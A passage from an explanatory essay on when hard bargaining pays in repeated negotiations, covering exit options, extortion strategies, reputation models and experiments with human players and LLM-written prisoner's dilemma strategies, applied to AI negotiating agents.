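The calculation assumes that the gain from hardness stays the same from deal to deal, that a counterparty who stays does nothing else in response, and that leaving is permanent. But a supplier may stay and pad its next quote, which would shrink *g* over time. It may also tell other suppliers, which would make replacements harder to find. Both effects would lower the threshold. On the other hand, an agent can watch for signs that a supplier is about to leave and soften its demands in time, which the formula doesn't account for.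 The savings figures that companies publish don't measure *q*, but a company could estimate it by comparing how many suppliers stop bidding after dealing with a hard agent and after dealing with a milder one.

### When nobody will come to the table

A hard-bargaining strategy can keep producing deals after it has begun to earn its user less in total than fair bargaining would. The user may never find out, because each deal still looks like a good one. A strategy becomes unusable when counterparties refuse to negotiate with anyone who uses it. Its user then earns nothing from it, even from people who could have gained from a deal.

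In the example, a counterparty expects 28 from negotiating with the hard agent and 47.5 from negotiating with the fair one. A supplier with room for only one more customer will choose the fair agent if it can. If every customer bargains hard, the supplier will still talk to one of them, because 28 is better than nothing. But if an agent demands 95 of the surplus of 100, and four in five negotiations still end in a deal, the counterparty expects to gain only 4. A supplier that spends 5 in staff time on each negotiation would then do better not to reply. So a strategy becomes unusable when the counterparty expects to gain less from a negotiation than it spends on it, or less than the same effort would earn elsewhere.

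Counterparties must also be able to recognise a hard bargainer before they meet it. Otherwise even the most extreme agent will get a first meeting with everyone, and only those it has already met will refuse to deal with it.

Several models of the prisoner's dilemma add an option to stay out. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025), staying out yields more than mutual defection and less than mutual cooperation. The population then tends to cycle. Defectors do well among cooperators until defectors are so common that staying out is better. Once most players have left, a few cooperators who deal with each other do better than those who stay out, and the cycle begins again. In a market, this would mean that hard bargaining is most useful when it is rare, and that it can drive away the trading partners it depends on.

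Hard bargaining can also hurt fair bargainers. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020) models players who meet at random for a single round and can refuse to play. The only stable result is that everyone refuses. When the players are in a network and keep meeting the same neighbours, some cooperation can survive. A person who can't tell fair strangers from hard ones will avoid both, so a market full of hard agents might lose the business that fair agents would have attracted.

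Leaving is more helpful in lasting relationships. In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb let players end their association and live alone. This improved the prospects of cooperation as long as the payoff from living alone was neither too high nor too low. If it is very low, the threat to leave isn't credible, and if it is high, players have no reason to stay. A mixture of defectors and conditional cooperators could also be stable for some payoffs, so the option to leave doesn't necessarily eliminate hard bargainers.

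*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a player who has provoked permanent retaliation must endure it to the end of the ordinary game, but can start again with someone else if opting out is allowed. The defector then has a chance to cooperate, but may exploit the new partner too.

### Known endings and rare encounters

Future deals give less reason for restraint when both sides know which deal will be their last. In a contract with three renewals, nobody can retaliate after the third, so both sides have reason to bargain hard over it. Good conduct at the second renewal then can't improve the third, so they have reason to bargain hard at the second as well. The same argument applies to the first. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that this reasoning makes mutual defection the only equilibrium in a repeated prisoner's dilemma whenever the players know the number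 of rounds. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls it perverse that repetition is unimportant here.

The argument requires both sides to be certain of the end date and of each other's aims. Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that in a long game with a fixed end, a slight doubt about what the other player wants makes nearly the full range of outcomes possible again. A supplier that is almost sure its customer cares only about money still has some reason to treat it well in the early years. But a company that has already decided to switch vendors loses little by bargaining hard at the final renewal, and if the vendor suspects this, it may bargain hard first.

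Long gaps between deals have a similar effect. At an interest rate of 10%, a company that negotiates once every five years has a δ of about 0.62 from one deal to the next. That is below the threshold of 0.83 for a counterparty that leaves 2% of the time, so hard bargaining pays, although it would not with an annual contract. If *q* is 0.2, the company should still bargain fairly. But if there is also only a 50% chance that the two sides will negotiate again, δ drops to 0.31 and hard bargaining barely pays even at that *q*.

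Some, but not all, language models take into account how long a game is likely to last. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI and Google in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten classic programs. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round, and the prompt included this figure. These chances work like discount factors of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so only the last is below 0.5, the level at which the threat of permanent retaliation begins to deter defection.

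Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash largely followed the theory, cooperating in 85% of its moves with the longest horizon, 77% with the middle one and 2% with the shortest. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of its moves, in the same order. After each of five phases, the researchers gave high-scoring players more copies and low-scoring ones fewer. With the shortest horizon, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o-mini died out. With the same models but the longest horizon, GPT-4o-mini gained a copy and Gemini did not.

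Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and their selection rule turned small differences in score into large differences in numbers. In the harshest tournament, Gemini's average score per move was 2.21, barely above GPT-4o-mini's 2.17. But the two models' cooperation rates differed too much for that rule to explain the gap. A principal who relies on an agent to judge how much the future matters should probably tell it how likely another deal is, and check that its conduct changes with that likelihood.

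### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found a form of hardness that seemed to survive repetition. They proved that one player in a long prisoner's dilemma can fix the relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does:

*s*<sub>X</sub> − *P* = χ(*s*<sub>Y</sub> − *P*), with χ above 1.

*s*<sub>X</sub> is the average score of the strategy's user, *s*<sub>Y</sub> is the counterparty's, and *P* is what each gets when both defect. If χ is 3, the user gains three points above *P* for every point the counterparty gains above *P*. The counterparty can make both gains larger or smaller but can't change the ratio. If it cares only about its own score, its best reply is to cooperate every time. With the usual payoffs, the user then averages 3.73 and the counterparty 1.91, while mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. Press and Dyson called such strategies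 extortionate.

The strategy depends only on the previous round. One version, with a χ of 3, begins by defecting. After that, it cooperates with a probability of 69% if both players cooperated in the last round, and 54% if it defected while the other cooperated. If the other player defected, it always defects. A buyer would act similarly if it made concessions only after the supplier did, and held some back even then. No single move looks outrageous, so the supplier may take many rounds to notice the pattern.

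If both players try extortion, each player's gain above *P* would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Both therefore get the payoff for mutual defection. Commenting on Press and Dyson's discovery, Stewart and Plotkin asked whether such strategies could arise and remain dominant in evolving populations. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) found that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution but can help cooperation to emerge. Once extortioners are common, they mostly meet each other and earn very little, which allows more cooperative strategies to spread.

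Extortion may still work for a player that can recognise its opponent. *The Art of War* reports a finding by Adami and Hintze that strategies of this family are generally unstable but can be effective when they adjust to the opponent's type, including copies of themselves. An AI agent that could identify copies of itself might deal fairly with them and extort everyone else.

The same mathematics produces generous strategies, which fix the relation around *R*, the payoff for mutual cooperation, instead of *P*. With a χ of 3, the generous player falls three points short of *R* for every point the counterparty falls short. It never scores more than the counterparty, but two generous players each get *R*.

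### How people respond to extortion

In theory, people should give in to an extortioner, because cooperating earns them more than resisting. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested this on 60 biology students at two German universities. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program that was either extortionate or generous, and either strongly (χ = 3) or mildly (χ = 1.5) so. The students did not know how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had.

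The extortionate programs outscored the students they played, while the generous programs scored lower than their student opponents. But the generous programs earned over 18% more money on average than the extortionate ones. The strongly extortionate program averaged €0.192 a round and the mildly extortionate one €0.208, compared with €0.235 and €0.237 for the generous programs.

The students' choices explain the difference. They cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and in 68% against the generous ones. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, their cooperation rose from 53% to 76% against the generous programs but only from 30% to 40% against the extortionate ones, and that smaller increase may have been due to chance. By the end, a third of the students facing extortion refused to cooperate at all.

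When students cooperated 10 percentage points less against strong extortion, they lost €0.011 a round, but the program lost about €0.029. In the questionnaire afterwards, more than half of all participants said a concern for equality had affected their decisions. A human supplier may likewise give up some profit to make a greedy customer lose more. Whether the supplier's AI agent would do the same depends on what the supplier has told it to value.

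The later paper *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite outcome over a longer game. People cooperated as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and their cooperation increased over time, although some people never became more cooperative. Half of the extortionate programs scored more than they would have through mutual cooperation. The published version, more cautiously titled *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, attributes the outcome to both the length of play and what the participants knew about their opponent.

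Knowing the opponent matters because punishing a program that cannot change is pointless. A supplier that learns a buyer's agent follows a fixed rule may accept the best terms the agent will give. A company that discloses how inflexible its agent is might therefore get better terms than one whose suppliers still hope to change its agent's behavior by punishing it. But the supplier could also use the information to leave sooner, and participants in these games could not leave.

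Extortion also does better when the extortioner has alternatives. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some participants had more power than their partners, including the chance to replace them. Of these 29 participants, 13 behaved like extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not extort, and their partners earned 16.1 instead of 22.1. This fits the exit calculation, in which easy replacement lowers the effective *q*. It is also the experiment that most resembles a large buyer dealing with small suppliers.

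Without such an advantage, extortion tends to fail. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort but succeed only in games where giving in is part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

Principals may still encourage extortion. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who extorted over 49 rounds earned less from the game than generous ones. They came out ahead only because the experimenters paid a €10 bonus for outdoing the other player. An agent has much the same incentive if its principal judges it by how far it beats each counterparty. People also seem to like having an extortioner represent them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas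 through extortion*, groups tended to elect representatives who made other groups contribute while holding back their own contributions.

### Aggressive strategies written by language models

When a principal tells an AI agent to be tough, the agent has to decide what that means over a long relationship. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o then turned the strategies into programs, which played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds.

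The models wrote 25 strategies of each kind for each of three prompt styles. One style described the game directly, another also asked the model to criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third disguised the game as a real situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols. The table gives the average payoff per round for GPT-4o's strategies under two of the styles.

| Strategy and opponent | Direct prompt | After self-criticism |
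|---|---|---|
| Aggressive against cooperative | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| Cooperative against aggressive | 1.55 | 2.53 |
| Aggressive against aggressive | 1.81 | 2.20 |
| Cooperative against cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 |

The aggressive strategies beat their cooperative opponents, as the extortionate programs beat the German students, but they earned less than cooperative strategies earned with one another. Most of the cooperative strategies resembled tit-for-tat, so they soon stopped cooperating with any opponent that exploited them. Claude's aggressive strategies did even worse, averaging 1.42 with the direct prompt against cooperative ones, which got 1.41.

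With the direct prompt, however, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies did better against other aggressive strategies than cooperative ones did, earning 1.81 compared with 1.55. Aggression could therefore persist in a population where it was already common. Willis and colleagues tested this by simulating populations of 12 players, in which successful players multiplied and others disappeared until only one kind was left. When all kinds started in equal numbers, the aggressive kind took over in 14% of the GPT-4o runs and 4% of the Claude runs, well below the 33% expected by chance. When 8 of the 12 players started out aggressive, their kind took over in 66% of the GPT-4o runs, about the rate expected by chance, and in 36% of the Claude runs.

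Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the test with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the strategies started in equal numbers, cooperative ones won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral ones did in the other two. But self-criticism made aggressive strategies more effective in all four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised their average payoff from 61% to 91% of what cooperative strategies earned, partly because the revised aggressive strategies cooperated more.

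Aggressive takeovers became more common for every model and prompt when noise gave each move a 10% chance of being reversed. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can mask aggression, since players can't be sure that an occasional defection was intended. A buyer's agent that bargains hard only occasionally, and blames a budget or a change in demand, might benefit from the same uncertainty.

Zúñiga Bolívar's paper is a single-author preprint. Each company's model also wrote the code for its own strategies, so differences between models may partly reflect coding skill. The design of both tests favours cooperation, because a match of 1,000 rounds gives retaliation far more time to work than an annual contract does, and the players cannot leave. A strategy's performance also depends heavily on its opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's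 Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

The advantage of cooperation may disappear in large, anonymous groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three more recent models write selfish and collective strategies for games in which many players share a resource or pay towards a common benefit. Each player saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. They then simulated 512 users, who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone's results were poor. A player in such a group can't retaliate only against the one who took too much, because it doesn't know who that was, and withdrawing its own cooperation hurts the cooperative players just as much.

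## When a reputation for toughness pays

A hard agent's record could help it by making later counterparties give in sooner, an effect the exit calculation in the previous section left out. A supplier that has watched a buyer walk away from every firm that held out for more has good reason to accept the buyer's first offer.

If such a record raised the hard agent's closing rate in the invented example from 80% to 95%, its advantage over the fair agent would grow from 4.5 to 14.25 per deal. With 2% of counterparties leaving each round, hard bargaining would then pay at any discount factor below 0.94, up from the earlier limit of 0.83. A company with annual contracts and an interest rate of 10% has a discount factor of 0.91, so hard bargaining would pay for it. Since the 1980s, economists have worked out how such a reputation could form, and their results are the best argument against the view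 that hard bargaining harms its user in the long run.

### Why a small doubt is enough

The standard example is the economist Reinhard Selten's story about a chain store. Say the chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town one local firm may open a rival shop. The firms decide one after another, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. If a firm stays out, the chain earns 2 in that town and the firm earns nothing. If the firm enters, the chain can either share the market, so that the firm earns 0.5 and the chain earns nothing, or start a price war, so that the firm loses 0.5 and the chain loses 1.

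Selten pointed out that if everyone reasons perfectly, the chain can't frighten off later rivals by fighting the first few, though common sense suggests it should. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will share. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier town in turn, as it did for the contract with three renewals, so all 20 firms enter.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed this story by supposing that the local firms see a small chance, say 10%, that the chain enjoys price wars and will start one against every entrant. An ordinary chain loses money on price wars but can pretend to enjoy them. If it shares a market even once, every later firm knows it is ordinary and enters, so it is better off fighting while many towns remain. The firms can work this out, so in equilibrium the first 17 stay out, and the chain earns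 34 from those towns without a price war. The 18th firm enters because the chain has too little left to protect. An ordinary chain then fights one time in three, and if it does, the next firm raises its estimate that the chain enjoys price wars from 10% to 25%.

Even a doubt far smaller than 10% can deter entry. A firm enters only if it thinks the chain is at least as likely to share as to fight. If the chain fights anyway, the estimated probability that it enjoys fighting at least doubles. Ten doublings would take an estimate of one in a thousand past 100%, so at most ten firms can have a reason to enter, whether the chain has shops in 20 towns or 2,000.

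With these payoffs, an ordinary chain fights the first rival if it is patient enough. If its discount factor is below one third, it shares the market instead, because a price war costs 1 now and the reward comes later. In the exit calculation, by contrast, hard bargaining was worthwhile only for a party that cared little enough about the future. The results differ because counterparties in the exit calculation respond to hard conduct by leaving, which ends the future gains from dealing with them, whereas the chain's rivals respond by no longer resisting.

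Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar conclusions from a different assumption about what potential rivals are unsure of. In their model, rivals suspect that the established firm may simply be following a rule, such as always cutting prices when somebody enters. A reputation is then worth more, and the firm will accept larger losses to get one, when more markets are still open to rivals and when the firm is more patient. The firm only has to make entry less profitable than a rival's alternatives, which doesn't require driving anyone out of business.

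The real cases that Milgrom and Roberts describe suggest, at most, that a reputation for toughness can keep rivals out. Early in the twentieth century, shipping companies sent out "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, but Milgrom and Roberts admit that it is hard to know whether the companies did this to frighten future rivals. When Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, it faced fierce price wars with Maxwell House. Milgrom and Roberts think these may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision to stay out of New York City.

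A buyer's agent that deals with thousands of small suppliers is in much the same position as the chain. A supplier that holds out for a higher price is like the local firm that enters, and the agent can either give in or drop it. Dropping a supplier loses the buyer one deal, which is a small loss if the next hundred suppliers hear of it and accept the first offer. Suppliers also have more reason to suspect a fixed rule when the negotiator is a program. A supplier may doubt that a human buyer would give up a good deal over 2%, but it can easily believe that someone configured software to do so.

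### One patient player and many brief ones

These results came from particular games. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a much more general one. One player stays in the game for a long time and meets a series of opponents who each play once but have seen all previous play. The long-run player's Stackelberg strategy is the fixed strategy it would most like to commit to if it could. If opponents assign any positive probability to the player always using that strategy, a sufficiently patient player can expect to earn almost as much as if it were committed to it. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only its own.

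The folk theorem allows almost any division of the gains between two patient parties. Here only one party is patient, and that party is sure to get nearly its favourite outcome.

One reason to be careful in applying this to a negotiating agent is that the proof covers games in which both sides move at the same time. In bargaining, one side usually makes an offer and the other responds, so observers learn only how an agent reacted to the offers it received. Fudenberg and Levine note that the result must be weaker in this case, because different strategies can look the same to observers. For instance, if no supplier ever asks for more, nobody finds out whether the agent would have refused.

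The Stackelberg strategy also need not be the toughest one available. Suppose a supplier won't bid unless it expects to keep at least 30 of a surplus of 100. A buyer known for demanding 90 then gets no bids, and it would do best with a reputation for demanding 70. If suppliers have spare capacity and bidding costs them almost nothing, the best demand may be 95. So the theorem supports a reputation for toughness only to the extent that counterparties will still negotiate.

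### When either side may be obstinate

In these games only the chain or the patient player has a reputation to build. Kreps and Wilson also considered a single rival that can enter repeatedly and may itself be the kind that always enters. Each side then tries to outlast the other, as in a game of chicken, even when both are nearly certain to lose money at the start.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, modeled bargaining as such a contest. Two parties are dividing a surplus of 1. Each has a small probability, *z*, of being obstinate, and is otherwise flexible. An obstinate party demands a fixed share and accepts only offers that give it at least that much. Neither side can tell which kind it is facing. The two demands add up to more than 1, so there is no deal until someone gives way. Meanwhile, the value of a deal shrinks at a rate *r*, which measures a party's impatience.

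A flexible party begins by making the same demand as an obstinate one, because revealing its flexibility would weaken its position. Abreu and Gul rely on a result from Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook on game theory. If one side has shown that it is flexible and there is any chance, however small, that the other is obstinate, the flexible side concedes the other's whole demand almost at once, provided offers can follow each other quickly. A party that moves at all from its original demand might therefore as well accept the other side's, so the negotiation becomes what economists call a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in.

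To see how fast each side gives in, call the parties *i* and *j* and their demands *a*<sub>i</sub> and *a*<sub>j</sub>. If *j* gives in now, it gets 1 − *a*<sub>i</sub>. Putting this off costs it *r*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>i</sub>) per unit of time. But if *i* gives in first, *j* gets *a*<sub>j</sub> instead, which is better by *a*<sub>i</sub> + *a*<sub>j</sub> − 1. If *i* were likely to give in very soon, *j* would certainly wait, and if *i* were very unlikely to, *j* would stop at once. The contest can continue only if the cost of waiting equals the expected benefit, which happens when *i* gives in at the rate

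λ<sub>i</sub> = *r*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>i</sub>) / (*a*<sub>i</sub> + *a*<sub>j</sub> − 1).

Suppose both sides demand 0.6 and both have an *r* of 0.1 per week. Each then gives in at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2 per week. Since a flexible party is no better off waiting than giving in at the start, it expects 0.4. The two together expect 0.8, so a fifth of the surplus is lost, nearly all of it through delay. If they had split the surplus evenly on the first day, each would have received 0.5.

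The longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. If the probability is 5% at the start, it rises to about 14% after five weeks and 37% after ten. It reaches 100% after −ln(0.05)/0.2 weeks, or about 15. By then every flexible party has given in, so if both sides are still holding out, both are obstinate and will never agree. Most contests are much shorter, and the average time to a deal is about two and a half weeks.

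The table shows how the outcome changes when one side is tougher, greedier or more patient than the other. The shares are what a flexible seller and a flexible buyer can expect.

| Case | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Longest possible contest (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand 0.6, *z* = 5%, *r* = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 15 |
| Seller's *z* is 20% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Buyer's *r* is 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 7.5 |
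| Seller demands 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 30 |
| Both demand 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 90 |

The second row is the theory's strongest argument for a tough reputation. When the buyer thinks the seller is obstinate with a probability of 20% instead of 5%, a buyer of unknown type gives in immediately three times out of four. The seller's expected share rises by 0.15, which is more than a third. The buyer loses nothing, because the seller's gain comes entirely from delay that the two avoid when a clear difference in reputation settles who will give in.

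The fourth row shows that asking for more can weaken a bargainer. A seller who demands 0.8 against a buyer who demands 0.6 has to give in more slowly to keep the buyer waiting, so the buyer takes longer to become convinced that she won't move. This makes her the weaker side, so she usually gives in at once, and her higher demand benefits only the buyer. In this theory, a reputation for never moving from a moderate demand is worth more than an equally strong reputation for never moving from an extreme one.

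Abreu and Gul also let each side choose among many possible demands and then made obstinacy very rare. If it becomes rare at the same rate on both sides, flexible parties choose demands that are almost compatible, and the delay disappears. Both sides can then pretend to be obstinate equally well, so neither gains from pretending, and the division depends on patience. Two equally patient parties split the surplus evenly. If the buyer is twice as impatient as the seller, the seller gets two thirds.

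Patience then becomes the reputation worth having. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* considers a party that doesn't know which of two levels of patience her opponent has. If obstinate types never change their demands, she gets almost exactly what she would get if she knew her opponent was the more patient type, usually with hardly any delay. An impatient opponent thus does as well as a patient one, as long as it doesn't reveal its impatience. This may be easier for an AI agent than for a tired human negotiator, because the agent can exchange messages for weeks at little cost. But its principal may still need the goods by Friday, and an agent that mentions the deadline loses the advantage.

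### Do people behave this way?

The theory requires people to imitate an obstinate bargainer, recognise that others may be doing the same, and give in at a carefully balanced rate. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer, 2015) tested it in laboratory experiments. Participants stated their demands and, if these were incompatible, held out until one side conceded. The researchers also introduced obstinate players, who never changed their demand, so that everyone else had somebody to imitate.

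Participants did imitate the obstinate players. Some did the opposite and opened with a demand compatible with the obstinate player's, so a hard bargainer would get what it wants from them without a fight. But participants made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer. Since the predicted delay already wastes much of the surplus, people who copy a hard bargainer may well waste more of it than the calculation above suggests.

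Malik, Mihm and colleagues used the same method in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information* to study who imitates the obstinate type. Men were more likely than women to do so, but only when participants did not know each other's gender. Pairs of men also took longer to agree than other pairs. The likelihood of a contest therefore depends on who the parties are and what they know about each other, as well as on patience and prior beliefs.

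Both experiments support the idea that an obstinate player changes how others bargain, but neither shows that a real company gains from a tough reputation over several years. The obstinate players were part of the design, and participants had no existing business with each other. The experiments also don't show how AI agents would behave in this contest. A language model might imitate obstinate types because its training data describes them, or give in early because its makers trained it to be agreeable.

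### Who can rely on a tough reputation

The theories agree that a reputation for toughness most benefits a party that others believe to be committed, facing counterparties who can neither commit themselves nor easily leave. The chain in Kreps and Wilson's model is a good example because the local firms it faces have no reputation of their own, and each can only enter or stay out of its one town.

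A counterparty's alternatives limit how much any reputation can win. If the workshop owner is known for never going below 95, the buyer will pay that when an equivalent machine costs 100 elsewhere. If another seller offers one for 90, he will go there, and the more firmly he believes in her reputation, the less time he will spend asking her for a discount first. She then loses the sale because he believes her, and her commitment also stops her from matching the rival's price, even though she would gain 30 by selling at 90.

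The counterparty's own ability to commit matters just as much. A small supplier that deals with a large retailer once is like one of Fudenberg and Levine's short-lived opponents, but a supplier that renews its contract every year has later deals to consider. Kreps and Wilson found that the chain does just as well against one rival that keeps returning as against many different ones, but only while the chain is certain what that rival wants. Once the chain thinks the rival might also be a fighter, the rival has a reason to hold out, because giving in would cost it money in every later round.

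A reputation for toughness also pays only if counterparties care mainly about their own gain. Some suppliers may react like the German students who resisted extortion at their own expense, and drop a customer widely known to be inflexible, even though in the models this would be a mistake. With such suppliers, a stronger reputation could lower the closing rate, in which case the 95% at the start of this section would be far too optimistic.

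Retail procurement probably comes closest to meeting all these conditions, although many of the small suppliers return every year. A maker of specialised parts that buys from two or three suppliers meets hardly any of them, and its agent would be starting a war of attrition with firms that can also hold out.

### Agents that cannot give in

Instead of slowly earning a reputation for toughness, a seller can use Schelling's idea of delegating the sale to an agent with strict orders. If the buyer is sure that these orders make the agent obstinate, the buyer puts the probability of obstinacy at 100% from the first message. Abreu and Gul show that as the probability that one side is obstinate approaches 100%, that side gets its greediest possible demand from every flexible counterparty. It fails only with counterparties that are also obstinate. If 5% of buyers are obstinate and the rest are flexible,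 an agent committed to demanding 90% of the surplus would average about 86%.

Few commercial agents are ordered to hold out for fixed terms. A company normally gives its agent a target and a limit, and the agent is free to settle anywhere between them. Abreu and Gul describe a party that demands a certain share but would accept 80% of it. A flexible opponent may then offer that 80%, which ends the negotiation if the party is one that would accept it. A supplier who suspects that a buyer's agent has a hidden limit has the same reason to look for it, so a firm tone doesn't turn an agent with flexible instructions into an obstinate type.

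Because an AI agent is software, a company could in principle show suppliers the agent's instructions. This would help a company whose agent really is inflexible, since suppliers could give in without a contest, but it would expose a company whose agent is only pretending. Refusing to show the instructions could also be revealing, because if inflexible agents can easily prove what they are, suppliers will assume that an agent without proof has room to move. The imitation on which all these theories depend would then stop working, and a company that wanted the benefits of obstinacy would also have to accept the drawbacks, including losing deals it would have liked to make.

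Publishing an agent's instructions damages its reputation for toughness more than rivals discovering them separately. Kreps and Wilson mention Paul Milgrom's point that a tough reputation can survive even if every rival knows the chain is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. The chain still has a reason to fight in front of rivals who might not know, so those who do know stay out too. Once the agent's instructions are published, everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. With a limited number of deals ahead, the reputation then collapses as it did in Selten's original story.

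Even proof of an inflexible instruction may not be enough, because the principal might still overrule the agent. Suppliers will also dismiss a proof as an error and keep holding out if they believe that the company never really binds its agent and that proofs are occasionally forged or misread. The company then has no reason to bind its agent, so the suppliers' belief turns out to be correct. Even a small rate of error could keep both sides in this position if the belief is firm enough.

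The greatest change comes when both sides can commit. In the symmetric example, where each side has a 5% chance of being obstinate, one negotiation in 400 fails because both parties are obstinate. If half of all companies gave their agents fixed demands of 0.6, one negotiation in four would fail for that reason alone. Each company might still find its own instruction sensible, since it is profitable whenever the other side is flexible, but it is a poor instruction because other companies use it too.

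Abreu and Gul discuss a version of the model by Shinsuke Kambe that resembles companies configuring their agents. Each side first chooses a demand, then with a known probability becomes unable to lower it. If that probability is small and similar on both sides, the parties choose nearly compatible demands and settle quickly, and their relative patience again determines their shares. The risk of getting stuck makes them more moderate. Kambe's bargainers know when they choose their demands that either side may get stuck, whereas a company that sets a fixed demand today may not realise that its supplier is about to do the same.

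One side could avoid the clash by committing first, provided the other sees the commitment before making its own. A retailer can publish its terms and let suppliers accept or reject them, which is roughly how large buyers already treat small suppliers. When the firms are of similar size, each has reason to try to commit first. A supplier that expects the buyer's agent to announce a fixed price could instruct its own agent to ignore the announcement, which would make the buyer's commitment useless.

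## How counterparties remember and respond

Suppose the workshop owner sold a machine for 95 last year after a week of tiny concessions, and the same buyer now needs another. He saw her offers but not her costs, so he had to guess whether she was greedy or had another customer waiting. He has forgotten most of the messages and mainly remembers what she was like to deal with. If he thinks badly of her, he can tell her less about what he needs, make a lower first offer, turn down a price he would take from someone else, or buy elsewhere.

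The calculations in earlier sections assumed that a counterparty recognises hard bargaining and then retaliates, leaves or gives in at a fixed rate. Real counterparties may overlook it, excuse it or mistake it for something worse, which changes how much the hard bargainer loses.

### What people take away from a negotiation

In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) developed the standard way to measure the impression a negotiation leaves. They first asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what had mattered to them in recent negotiations. The answers fell into 20 categories, which negotiation scholars sorted into the four parts of subjective value: terms, self, process and relationship. They used these to write a 16-question survey, the Subjective Value Inventory, which was later given to AI agents in the MIT competition.

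To test whether the survey predicted anything, Curhan and colleagues gave it to 104 master's students at MIT after an exercise in which pairs negotiated the sale of recycling equipment. On some issues one side's gain was the other's loss, on some the two sides could trade concessions on issues they valued differently, and on others both wanted the same thing. Students who earned more points felt better about the terms, but their points did not correlate significantly with how they felt about themselves, the process or the relationship.

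People can judge the terms of a deal only roughly because they rarely learn the best price the other side would have accepted. The participants in Project Deal who didn't notice that a weaker agent represented them were in the same position. A hard bargainer may therefore take most of the surplus without the counterparty realising it, as long as the way it bargains doesn't make the counterparty feel badly treated.

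Near the end of the course, the students rated three former counterparts as possible teammates for a later graded exercise, and the ratings helped decide the teams. Students who had reported higher subjective value from the equipment sale rated their counterpart from that sale higher, while the points they had earned made no difference. The same pattern held for whether they would want that person as a business partner, recommend them to a friend or stay in touch. If anything, students who had earned more points were slightly less interested in further contact, though this result was only marginally significant.

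Grades in this course depended entirely on bargaining results, so students had good reason to recruit the toughest negotiator available. They instead preferred people who had left them feeling good, which suggests the impression mattered a lot. But choosing a teammate isn't the same as choosing an opponent. The researchers also did not assign anyone to bargain hard, so the study links feelings to later choices without showing which tactics produced those feelings. In other experiments, ambitious opening offers tended to leave the people who received them less satisfied, even though they raised the price.

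### How the impression affects the next deal

In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) had people negotiate twice. Those who came out of the first round with higher subjective value did better in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterpart, even after controlling for first-round earnings. They were also more willing to negotiate with the same person again, while first-round earnings did not predict that willingness.

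This finding links good feelings to higher later earnings for the negotiator who has them. It doesn't directly show that hard bargainers do worse next time, though it is often taken as proof of that. If the buyer leaves the first deal resentful, the result suggests that he will earn less in the second and that he and the seller will create less value together. The seller loses if the buyer's part falls by less than the total, and gains if it falls by more. Suppose the total falls from 50 to 44. If the buyer's part falls from 25 to 22, the seller loses 3, but if it falls to 17, she gains 2. She would more clearly be harmed if the buyer became reluctant to deal with her again.

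Good feelings may not always help. In *The Dark Side of Subjective Value in Sequential Negotiations*, Becker and Curhan (2018) investigated a case in which pride and anger carry over from one negotiation to the next.

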